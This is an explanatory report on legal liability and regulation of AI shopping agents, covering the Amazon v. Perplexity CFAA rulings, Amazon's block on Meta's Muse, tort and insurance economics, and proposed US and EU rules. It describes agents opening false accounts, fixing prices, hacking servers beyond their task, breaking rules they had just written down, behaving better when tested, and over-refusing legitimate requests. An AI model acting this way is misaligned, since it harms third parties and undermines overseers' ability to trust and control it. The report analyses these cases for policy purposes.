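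Perplexity replied that customers should be free to choose their own AI. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and payment details at the checkout. In its appeal, Perplexity argued that Amazon's reading of the law would let platforms use criminal statutes to block competing technology that their users had chosen to install, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026). The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* quotes Perplexity as saying that Amazon's real motive is that agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with".

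The advertising gives Amazon a motive to exclude even harmless agents, though its security concerns may still be valid. That motive helps explain why Perplexity hid its agent's identity. Amazon also turns away agents that identify themselves. Modern Retail (2025) reports that Amazon added a rule against ChatGPT-User, which ChatGPT uses to fetch live information. Such rules give builders a reason not to identify their agents, since an unidentified agent may get in.

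### The injunction and the appeal

On 9 March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in California, ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's customer accounts while the case continued. She found that Amazon would probably win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In her view, Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, not just the customers', to enter password-protected accounts. She relied on an earlier case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that kept using Facebook's site after Facebook told it to stop.

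The order never took effect. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, paused it within days, as Bloomberg's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports. The court cancelled the order on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no other federal appeals court had considered how the law applies to AI agents.

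To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The three judges decided the appeal on the word "accessed". Their reasoning went roughly as follows:

- The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is a tool, so it cannot be the one that accesses Amazon.
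- In an earlier case, the Supreme Court had defined access as entering a computer system or a part of it.
- Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send instructions, but they never contact Amazon's servers directly. The user's computer does that, so the user is the one who enters.

The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused. If Perplexity had broken the law, its customers might be criminally liable for helping it, and the judges doubted that Congress had intended this.

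The judges were also unconvinced by Amazon's evidence of harm. SCC Online reports that they considered a worse shopping experience a rather abstract injury, and thought users would blame the Assistant they had chosen for it. The evidence of a cybersecurity risk was limited. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), the court thought a ban would "impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology.

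The decision is narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the judges wrote (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways, such as under tort law, and they noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* adds that a company might count as accessing a site itself if it had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the site directly. The judges were also only estimating Amazon's chances of winning, based on the evidence so far.

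### What has happened since August?

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless" in its petition (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September.

Ten days later, Amazon began blocking Muse, an agent that Meta had launched that month. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and had already asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from the assistant. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could use passwords held in secure storage without seeing them. The Paypers reports that Muse also asks users to confirm purchases, and that a separate monitoring agent must approve anything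 Muse sends to the internet.

An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which normally work with the agreement of the restaurants whose meals they sell. The comparison is reasonable for a company that sells its own service on top of someone else's, but less convincing if an agent is more like a browser, since people don't ask a shop's permission before visiting its website in Safari. The appeal court did not choose between these comparisons.

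On 21 September Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This complaint and the action against Muse both rely more on contract law than on hacking law.

Perplexity asked the court to dismiss the amended lawsuit. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). The judge then removed parts of the lawsuit but allowed the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 1 December 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). If the mobile version contacts Amazon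 from Perplexity's servers, the appeal court's reasoning may not protect it.

### How does the ruling change incentives?

A builder now faces less risk under hacking law if its agent works through the customer's own computer. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) therefore advises AI companies to think carefully about product design. Meta's Muse runs on a virtual machine with its own browser, so Meta may be less able than Perplexity to rely on the ruling. But running an agent through the customer's computer changes who is legally responsible without making the agent behave better. The agent in the restaurant example could open five false accounts as easily from its owner's laptop as from its developer's servers.

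Builders still face other claims. Ropes & Gray lists breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property, in this case a server. The firm describes how hiQ, a data company that collected public data from LinkedIn, won an important appeal over hacking law. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting data and using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

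That remedy is easier to use against a company that has itself accepted a site's terms. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that Amazon's conditions of use are an agreement with the shopper, not with Meta.

**Owners.** The judges treated the user as the one accessing the site but did not decide what she might be liable for. Their concern about criminal liability suggests they would be reluctant to treat an ordinary shopper as a hacker, though she could still be breaching the site's terms. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He worries that people could accidentally face serious legal liability if they had to research whether they were allowed to visit every site they use.

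A shop is unlikely to sue many of its own customers, because each case would cost more than it recovered and the publicity would be bad. Closing an account costs the shop little, and losing an account might matter more to an owner than a small claim for damages. But closing accounts would often punish people who can't correct the problem. An owner can't add an identifying label to Muse, and can only stop using it or switch to another agent.

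Now that hacking law is weaker, sites have more reason to rely on technical barriers, such as limits on how quickly anyone can request pages and software that detects automated visitors. They can also use a file called robots.txt to ask named programs to avoid certain pages, though programs can ignore it. Search Engine Journal found that on 22 September Amazon's file listed 99 programs that Amazon wanted off the entire site, including Google's shopping agent. Amazon could not list Muse because Meta had not published a label for it.

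Amazon can afford to build detection systems, while a small reservation site may have to choose between letting nearly everyone in and annoying its human customers with extra checks. Technical barriers also tend to exclude well-behaved agents along with misbehaving ones, because detecting automated browsing doesn't reveal whether an agent is trying to buy one item or hoard reservations.

### When does a platform's interest match that of other people?

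How a platform charges can determine whether it cares about a victim's loss. In the restaurant example, the agent reserved four tables, kept one and released three. The restaurant refilled only one of those three. Without the agent, four groups of diners would have booked and turned up.

| How the reservation site charges the restaurant | Income without the agent | Income with the agent |
|---|---|---|
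| $2 for every booking, even if the customer cancels | $8 | $10 |
| $2 for every table whose diners turn up | $8 | $4 |

A site that charges for every booking gains $2 from the agent's misconduct, at least until the restaurant notices and moves to a competitor. A site that charges only when diners turn up loses $4, so it has a reason to look for false accounts. Neither site has much reason to care about the couple who lost their table to the agent, because it earns as much from one group of diners at that table as from another.

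Price fixing by sellers' agents can benefit a marketplace at its shoppers' expense. Suppose a marketplace takes 10% of each sale, and sellers' agents learn to keep the price of an item at $12 instead of $10. If monthly sales fall from 100 to 90, the marketplace's commission rises from $100 to $108. The higher commission gives the marketplace a reason to leave the agents alone, though it might still act to stop shoppers from leaving or because it fears competition authorities.

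Platforms protect third parties most reliably when the harm also reaches the platform or its paying customers, as with stolen passwords, overloaded servers and disputed payments. They have less reason to act when the victim has no relationship with the platform or when the misconduct brings in fees. A platform's interests also conflict with its customers' when it blocks an agent that would have found them a better deal.

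Sites that earn money differently can make opposite decisions about the same agent. Shopify, which supplies software to online shops, confirmed that Muse could complete purchases through its platform at about the time Amazon blocked the agent. Shopify has no advertising business on Amazon's scale to protect, so a sale through an agent is probably worth nearly as much to it as any other sale.

A platform that wants to stop only misbehaving agents needs to know which agent it is dealing with and who runs it. Banning an account has little effect on an owner who can open another one or who stays anonymous, as the owner of the agent MJ Rathbun did. Technical identification could help, but builders have little reason to adopt it voluntarily while the largest online shop blocks agents that identify themselves.

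## Would liability make owners and builders restrain their agents?

Liability makes a person or company pay for harm to others, which gives them a financial reason to prevent it. In the earlier example, a breach earns the owner $40 and costs other people $100. She is better off restraining her agent only if victims would recover the $100 from her more than 40% of the time.

That calculation assumes she has $100. Suppose she has only $30, and her gain is something a court can't take from her, such as a dinner she has already eaten. The most she can lose is $30, so she is better off tolerating the breach even if victims trace it to her every time.

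### What if the owner cannot pay?

Someone is judgment-proof if she has too few assets to pay for the harm she causes. The American economist Steven Shavell argued in 1986 that such a person has too little reason to be careful and too much reason to engage in the risky activity, because she would pay for only part of the harm.

An owner with assets A who would owe D therefore restrains her agent only if

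p·min(D, A) > g

where p is the chance that a victim traces the breach and wins, min(D, A) is the smaller of D and A, and g is her gain. If she had $80 instead of $30, victims would have to succeed more than half the time. Companies can be judgment-proof too. A start-up with $1 million in the bank has no more to lose from causing $50 million of harm than from causing $1 million. An owner with plenty of money can also protect it by running her agent through a company that has none.

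Punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation, can make up for a low chance of tracing. If victims succeed 5% of the time, an owner would have to pay $2,000 for each $100 of harm to face the full cost on average. But the US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom be ten or more times the compensation, so an owner who causes $100 of harm would usually pay at most about $1,000 in total. Her expected payment would then be $50, enough to deter her if she gains $40 but not if she gains $60. Courts also generally reserve punitive damages for conduct worse than carelessness, and a larger award does not further deter an owner who has only $30.

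Compulsory insurance would help where owners lack the assets to compensate victims. Many countries require it of drivers, so that a victim gets paid even if the driver is poor. If agents' owners had to be insured too, and victims always recovered their losses, an insurer would have to charge about $100 more for each breach it expected. An owner who gained only $40 from a breach would then choose an agent that obeyed the rules. But insurance can't compensate for poor tracing. If victims recovered their losses only 5% of the time, the insurer would expect to pay out $5 per breach, and could charge so little that the owner would still profit from the breach.

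Liability insurance also works only if the insurer can tell a careful agent from a careless one. If every owner pays the same premium, none of them saves money by restraining her agent, and an owner who had something to lose now has less reason to restrain it because she is covered. Insurers could ask for test results or make owners pay the first part of each claim. At present they would have little evidence to judge agents by, because developers publish so little about the safety of their agents.

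Lawmakers can also make the builder liable, because it usually has more money than the owner. Blocking duplicate accounts would cost the developer with 10,000 customers a total of $68,000 a year, so it would add the block only if victims recovered more than 13.6% of their losses from the developer.

Victims might find it easier to claim against a developer than against an owner. A victim who can tell which company's agent was involved doesn't need to find out who was running it. Small claims also become worth pursuing when many victims can combine them against one company, whereas no lawyer would sue a single diner over a restaurant's $120 loss. And if the developer raises its price to cover claims, as in Tsoy's model, owners without assets pay in advance for some of the harm their agents do.

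Liability can restrain a builder only if the builder has money and is within a court's reach. OpenClaw, for example, is a free open-source project, and an owner can choose a model whose maker is in another country. Prison can deter people who have no money, but a prosecutor has to find them first and usually prove what they knew or intended.

### How do the liability rules differ?

Courts use several rules to decide who pays for harm, and these rules differ in what a victim has to prove and in who has a reason to prevent it.

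| Rule | What the victim must prove | What the owner has reason to do | What the builder has reason to do | If nobody foresaw the agent's act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant was careless, and this caused the harm | Give sensible instructions and supervise | Add safeguards that a court would consider reasonable | The victim usually loses |
| Strict liability | The defendant's agent caused the harm | Take precautions and avoid uses that do more harm than good | Take precautions and withdraw agents that do more harm than good | The defendant pays |
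| Product liability | The agent was defective, and the defect caused the harm | Little, since the rule targets makers and sellers | Design, test and give warnings | Depends on how the law defines a defect |
| Vicarious liability | Someone working for the defendant did wrong on the job | Choose and supervise agents carefully | Little, unless it runs the agent itself | The defendant pays if the act was part of the job |

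In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence. A person is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the chance of that harm. By this test the owner in the example is negligent, because giving up a $40 gain would have saved other people $100. But a court would also ask whether she could have foreseen the harm, and she might reply that she asked for a table and never imagined five false accounts.

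It may become harder for builders to argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (Hawthorne, 2026) notes that leaders of prominent AI companies have recently said that even the most sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions, and that third parties may suffer. A victim can use such a statement to help show that the company foresaw the danger, though the company can also use it to support an argument that no reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm.

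Courts would also have to decide how much supervision is reasonable. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that agents often act too quickly and too often for people to supervise them in detail. He also said that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). A court could hardly blame an owner for not reading every step her agent took, but it might expect her to use an automatic monitor.

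Shavell found that negligence can work better than strict liability when the defendant has little money. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm, an approval step that costs its owner $25 would reduce the chance to 2%, and she has $300. If victims always trace the harm, her expected costs are:

| | Without the approval step | With the approval step |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 10% × $300 = $30 | $25 + 2% × $300 = $31 |
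| Negligence | 10% × $300 = $30 | $25 |

Under strict liability, the owner saves a dollar by leaving out the step, although it would prevent $80 of expected harm. Under negligence, she adds it because a careful owner owes nothing if an accident happens anyway.

Strict liability has the advantage that it also affects how much people use agents. Suppose a careful owner's agent still causes $5 of harm a month but is worth only $3 a month to her. Under negligence, she keeps running it because she has done nothing careless. Under strict liability, she stops if victims can find her and she can pay. Victims also don't have to prove what a reasonable developer would have done, which may be hard for an outsider. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress at the September hearing to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability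 for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

A victim who sues under product liability law often has to show that the builder could have chosen a safer design. That would be easy to show in the case of the false accounts, but much harder for an agent that breaks a rule once in 10,000 tasks for reasons its builder doesn't understand.

American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Dickinson Wright cites a 2025 case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. It would settle the matter by classifying AI systems as products, according to a press release from Hawley's office. The contents list in the Senate Judiciary Committee's copy of the *AI LEAD Act* includes separate sections on the liability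 of developers and deployers, and one on "unconscionable liability limitations", which suggests an attempt to restrict contract terms that protect AI companies.

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if she told them not to. She isn't liable if the employee was acting for his own purposes. Dickinson Wright argues that a company can't use this defence for an AI agent, because the law regards software as its user's tool. But vicarious liability requires someone other than the employer to have done wrong, and software that has no legal duties can't breach one. A court could instead ask whether the same act by a human employee would have been wrongful, or legislators could give agents duties, as O'Keefe proposes.

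A builder may also count as its customer's legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday*, another case that Dickinson Wright describes, a federal court in California let a job applicant argue that a company selling AI hiring software could be liable for discrimination as the employer's agent.

### Which losses count?

Even the strictest liability rule doesn't help victims whose kind of loss isn't covered by law. American courts usually don't make a careless person pay for a stranger's lost income unless that person also injured the stranger or damaged the stranger's property. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, for example, local businesses sued the gas company for the income they lost when residents moved away. California's Supreme Court rejected their claim in 2019.

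The restaurant in the booking example is in a similar position, because it lost $120 in sales but nobody damaged its property. It might do better by claiming fraud, since the agent used invented names, but it would probably have to show that somebody intended to deceive it. The couple who missed their table would be even less likely to win a claim. The reservation site could sue the owner for breach of contract, though its own losses might be trivial. D in the owner's condition may therefore be close to zero for much of the everyday misconduct that owners gain from, no matter how good the tracing is.

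### Can liability reward not looking?

If a law punishes only people who knew about a breach, checking an agent's records can make its owner worse off. Suppose the developer with 10,000 customers could inspect its agents' records for $10,000 a year. If it finds the false accounts, it must either spend $68,000 on the block or knowingly let them continue and risk a large award of damages. If it never inspects the records, it avoids both expenses, a total of $78,000, and owes no damages.

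Courts have partly closed this gap. American law can treat someone as knowing a fact if she believed it was very likely true and deliberately avoided confirming it. This rule would apply to a developer that received complaints and told its staff not to investigate, but not to an owner who never wondered how her agent got the table.

Liability can also depend on what the defendant should have known. A victim then has to point to warning signs, and the clearest ones often come from testing and record-keeping that a company can choose not to do. Strict liability avoids much of this problem because the developer pays whether it knew or not, and so gains by finding cheap ways to prevent claims. Even then, detailed records may help victims prove which agent harmed them, so a developer might keep fewer records unless the law requires them or lets a court assume that missing records would have supported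 the victim.

### Does heavy liability deter useful agents or favour large firms?

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. In principle, a company that pays for exactly the harm it causes should give up only products that do more harm than good. But courts make mistakes, and a company that expects to pay for accidents it didn't cause may withdraw a useful agent.

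Liability can also be too heavy when a product benefits outsiders as well as harming them. A company that sells vaccines pays when one injures a patient but earns nothing from the strangers who avoid infection because others are immune. In the 1980s several American companies stopped making childhood vaccines as lawsuits multiplied. Congress responded in 1986 with a scheme that compensates injured people without proof of fault, and a tax on each dose now pays for it. Some agents may similarly benefit strangers, for instance by finding and reporting security faults in widely used software, but the case for special treatment is much weaker for an agent that hoards restaurant tables.

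Heavy liability could favour large companies because some of its costs are the same whatever a company's size. Suppose testing, legal advice and the minimum insurance cost $1 million a year. That would be 10 cents per customer for a company with 10 million customers, but $100 per customer for the developer with 10,000, or 42% of its subscription revenue.

However, the judgment-proof problem favours small companies, because a start-up can lose only the little it has in court, while a large company could lose billions. If careful companies raise their prices to cover claims, customers may move to a start-up that ignores the danger and charges less. Compulsory insurance would remove this advantage, but its fixed costs would make it harder for small companies to compete. Lawmakers could require less insurance for agents that can't make payments or open accounts, since those agents can do less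 damage.

### Existing law in California and the European Union

California passed AB 316 in 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Under the law, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada tried a similar argument about its chatbot.

AB 316 covers both builders and owners, but it creates no new right to sue. A victim must still prove negligence or some other wrong. Defendants can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the agent's act, that the act didn't cause the harm or that somebody else shares the blame. In the booking example, the woman couldn't use "my agent did it" as a defence, but she could still make the stronger argument that she had no way of expecting it.

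The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further for the injuries it covers, making manufacturers liable for defects even if they were careful. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't use the directive itself to sue a private company and have to rely on existing national law until the new rules are in place.

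The directive deals with several difficulties in suing over AI:

- A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if it refuses.
- If a case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a victim may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, was likely.
- When judging whether a product is defective, a court considers its ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.
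- The manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person.

A manufacturer can still escape liability for an agent's unforeseen act if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

The directive compensates people for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It would help a man whose family photographs were deleted by a stranger's agent, but not a restaurant that lost income because an agent left three of its tables empty. It doesn't make owners liable, and it exempts free open-source software that isn't supplied commercially. A separate proposal on AI liability would have made it easier to prove that users of AI systems were at fault, but the European Commission abandoned it in 2025. An owner's liability therefore depends mainly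 on national law.

### Who intends a break-in that an agent carries out?

American law against hacking was written for people. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it an offence to cause damage recklessly, but even that offence requires intentional, unauthorised access to a computer. Dickinson Wright points out that an agent that breaks into a server to finish its task doesn't intend anything in the usual legal sense, and that the company running it may not have known. Ohm made a similar point at the September hearing.

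The gap could widen if other courts follow the appeal court in Amazon's case against Perplexity and treat the owner, not the builder, as the one who accesses a site when an agent works through the owner's computer. If only the builder knew about a break-in, neither might be liable, because the owner didn't intend it and the builder may not have accessed anything.

Victims and states are trying other laws. Dickinson Wright reports that the nonprofit suing OpenAI, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, relies on California's hacking and unfair competition laws. Florida's attorney general relies on consumer protection law and wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models unless an outside party has approved its safeguards. Such an order could restrain a builder even when nobody can put a price on the harm. Ohm told senators that the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair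 and deceptive practices, together with state tort law, could also make AI companies accountable.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026 Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced a bill to deal with agents that hack. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, describes separate tests for the two kinds of defendant:

| Defendant | When it would be liable |
|---|---|
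| Operator (the owner, in most cases) | It knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking |
| Developer | It knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place |

Developers could face criminal as well as civil liability. The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

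The test for operators could still be hard to apply if the agent itself must have been reckless. Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and a court might find that as hard to attribute to an agent as an intent to break in. Hawley, however, attributes the recklessness to the user. In an article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he wrote that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". A court could apply that version by looking at what the owner knew and which safeguards she switched off.

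Krishnan describes Hawley as pushing for strict liability for developers, but the test that MeriTalk reports is closer to negligence, because a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable. That test would give developers a reason to restrict what agents can do on other people's computers. The words "had reason to know" also make it riskier for developers to skip testing a model's hacking skills, though a company that publishes thorough tests would still give prosecutors the clearest evidence of what it knew.

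The bill addresses the judgment-proof problem better than damages alone would. Murphy said it would force the heads of large AI companies "to develop responsibly or face prison time". That threat could influence the head of a start-up with no assets as well as the head of a rich company. The threat could also make executives too cautious, since they may refuse to release a useful agent if they personally risk prison while their shareholders collect most of the profit.

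Its main limitation is that it covers only hacking. It might have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, but it would probably not cover opening false accounts on a reservation site, price fixing by petrol stations' agents, or a false blog post about a software developer. Owners have more to gain from some of these acts than from a break-in they never wanted.

Hawley argues that AI agents are products and that companies should pay for the harm reckless products cause. He predicted at the hearing that liability would make companies "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their models. In November the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for liability rules for AI in general, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

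Many of Hawley's Republican colleagues are more worried about falling behind China, as Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst made clear at the hearing. President Trump prefers the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September, which he called "morally binding". The Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could stop being morally bound.

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion article, argues that liability would have a chilling effect on American AI and that only the people who commit a crime should be held responsible for it. It compares the bill to making car manufacturers liable when robbers use their cars to get away. The comparison is fair if an owner orders her agent to break into a bank's computers. It works less well if she asked for something lawful and the agent broke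 in without being told to, because that is more like a car whose brakes fail. The developer is then best able to prevent the harm.

The bill had not become law by late November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists it among the proposals that might shape the next Congress, which meets in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

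Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections. Lau and colleagues give them 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A liability law would therefore need votes from several Republicans besides Hawley, and perhaps many more if Trump opposed it.

Another proposal, the CLAIM Act from Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Crowell & Moring group it with Hawley and Murphy's bill as a measure on hacking. States may act sooner than Congress, and Lau and colleagues note that Democrats won attorney general offices in five more states, including Texas and Ohio.

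### What happens when several companies' agents are involved?

Most of these rules are easiest to apply when one company built the agent and one person ran it. They would be harder to apply if the woman's personal assistant got her table by passing the task along a chain of agents from four companies.

| Company | What its agent does | What the company could argue |
|---|---|---|
| A, personal assistant | Asks B's agent for a table on Saturday | It hired a legitimate booking service |
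| B, booking service | Asks C's agent to watch for cancellations, then reserves all four tables | It opened no accounts |
| C, alert service | Asks D's agent for five accounts and checks the site every few seconds | B wanted fast results and said nothing about limits |
| D, account service | Registers five accounts under invented names | It didn't know what they were for |

Each company can say that it foresaw only part of what happened. Instructions may also change as agents pass them on. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, points out that responsibility is uncertain even with a single agent if it follows an ambiguous instruction, exceeds its authority through an error or acts on hidden instructions from an outsider (prompt injection). In the firm's example, an agent asked to "book a good hotel in New York" could book a much more expensive room than the user expected. In a chain of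 agents, any of these problems can happen at each step.

Dividing liability can leave no company with a reason to prevent harm. Suppose the breach costs other people $100, and any one of the four companies could have prevented it for $40. If a court makes each pay a quarter of the harm, each owes $25, which is less than the cost of prevention. So none of them prevents the breach, although doing so would save the four companies $60 in total.

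Many legal systems use joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full $100 from any responsible company. This protects the victim if D has no money. But a company that has paid can usually recover the others' shares from them, so if all four can pay, each again expects to lose about $25. A law that placed the whole $100 on one company chosen in advance would give that company a reason to spend the $40. But legislators would have to know which company could prevent the harm most cheaply, and that may differ from task to task.

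The companies could solve this by contract. A might agree to pay B $40 to prevent false accounts, and B might promise to cover all claims. Lawyers would have no time to negotiate when agents find one another within seconds, but the agents might accept standard terms automatically. Dickinson Wright notes that nearly every American state already recognises contracts made by "electronic agents", even if no person reviewed the deal. Victims would still recover little if the company that accepted all the liability had no assets.

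The new laws differ in how well they cover chains of agents. AB 316 applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, but each company can still blame the others. The EU directive can make the manufacturer of a product and the manufacturer of a faulty component liable together, but D's account service may not count as a component of A's assistant if C's agent found the service on its own. Hawley and Murphy's bill applies to an operator only if they knowingly run the agent that does the hacking. If C's agent had broken into the reservation site, the woman could say that she didn't know the agent existed, and A and B could say that C was running it.

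Victims also have to work out which company caused their loss. In *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case, two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction and a pellet hit a third man in the eye. He couldn't prove who had fired it, so the court held each hunter liable unless he could show that the shot wasn't his. This worked because the victim knew who both hunters were and could show that both had been careless. The restaurant sees five invented customers and would need records from four companies just to learn who was involved.

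Finding out whose agents caused harm can depend on lucky clues. In May 2026, an attack involving hundreds of software packages forced RubyGems, a site where programmers share code, to pause new registrations. According to Dickinson Wright, independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some of the packages had "oai" in their names. OpenAI says it is investigating.

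## What could rules on agent design, identity and access change?

A lawsuit comes after the harm and needs a defendant. Other rules could work earlier, by requiring builders to make agents that refuse to break the law, by making agents easier to trace, or by setting conditions for their access to websites.

### Should the law require agents that refuse to break it?

A duty to build law-following agents would change a builder's incentives partly because it would also bind rivals. In the earlier example, blocking duplicate accounts cost the developer $68,000 a year, of which $48,000 came from customers who left for an agent that got more tables. If the law required every agent to include the block, those customers would gain nothing by switching to another agent covered by the law, and the cost would fall to $20,000 in engineers' time. Some might still switch to a foreign agent or run a free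 model at home, which would reduce the saving.

The case for such a duty is strongest where agents work for a government. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge. Lawsuits and prosecutions restrain officials only weakly, because officials may have immunity and a president can pardon them. Governments therefore also rely on checks that come before any harm, such as oaths, careful hiring and court orders. Few participants disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human agents. They disagreed about private companies, and some thought rules like those on employers' liability could be enough.

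A government that wants to break the law could also weaken the duty, for instance by retraining the agents it has bought. The duty would need an enforcer that the officials using the agents can't overrule, such as a court or an inspector who reports to the legislature.

Under the duty, private owners would lose convenience as well as illegal gains. An agent that is unsure about the law may refuse legitimate requests, and it may refuse some people more than others. In the workshop's example, an agent learns that men commit more violent crime and refuses a man's request that it would have granted to a woman. People also often resent perfect enforcement of laws they support, such as speed limits.

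### How could a regulator test for obedience?

AI models have become much better at legal questions. O'Keefe and colleagues report results for GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3, two models that are now old. GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, and o3 earned several A+ grades in law school exams. But an exam tests whether an agent knows the law, and an agent that knows a rule may still break it. Agents in the office experiments often wrote down a rule just before breaking it. A regulator would learn more by giving an agent tasks in which breaking the law helps it succeed and watching what it does.

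Such a test would have to be large. If an agent commits no violations in n independent tasks, we can be 95% confident that its true violation rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it breaks the law less than once in 1,000 tasks would therefore take about 3,000 tasks without a violation, and those tasks would have to resemble its real work. The results could still mislead if the builder trained the agent on leaked test questions, or if the agent behaved better when it recognised a test. Similarly, regulators discovered in 2015 that Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that reduced emissions only under laboratory conditions.

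Many laws require people to act reasonably, which is harder to test because there may be no agreed answer. In one comparison discussed at the workshop, both jurors and language models judging whether someone was careless gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and effectiveness. An agent that judged its own behaviour this way might consider five booking accounts acceptable if most other agents also used five.

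A different proposal would ignore the agent's reasoning and count its conduct as unreasonable if the agent injures people more often than the average for all humans and AIs doing the same activity. But applying this test would require knowing which injuries each agent caused.

### How could a site know whose agent it is dealing with?

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each running copy of an AI system should have an identifier, linked to information that others can look up. A shop could check whether the system had a safety certificate, and an investigator could find out whom to contact after an accident. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and other colleagues added ways to tie an agent to a person or company and to report and undo harmful actions.

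An identifier is of little use if anyone can copy it, as with a user-agent string. Signed web requests solve this problem with a pair of digital keys:

1. The developer publishes one key and keeps the other secret.
2. The agent's software uses the secret key to add a signature to each request. The signature covers the site's address and expires after a short time.
3. The site uses the published key to check the signature.

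An agent can sign its requests with a secret key, and an impostor without the key can't produce a valid signature. In 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began to recognise agents that sign their requests, including OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. Visa announced a system for shopping agents based on the same method, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, began work on a common version.

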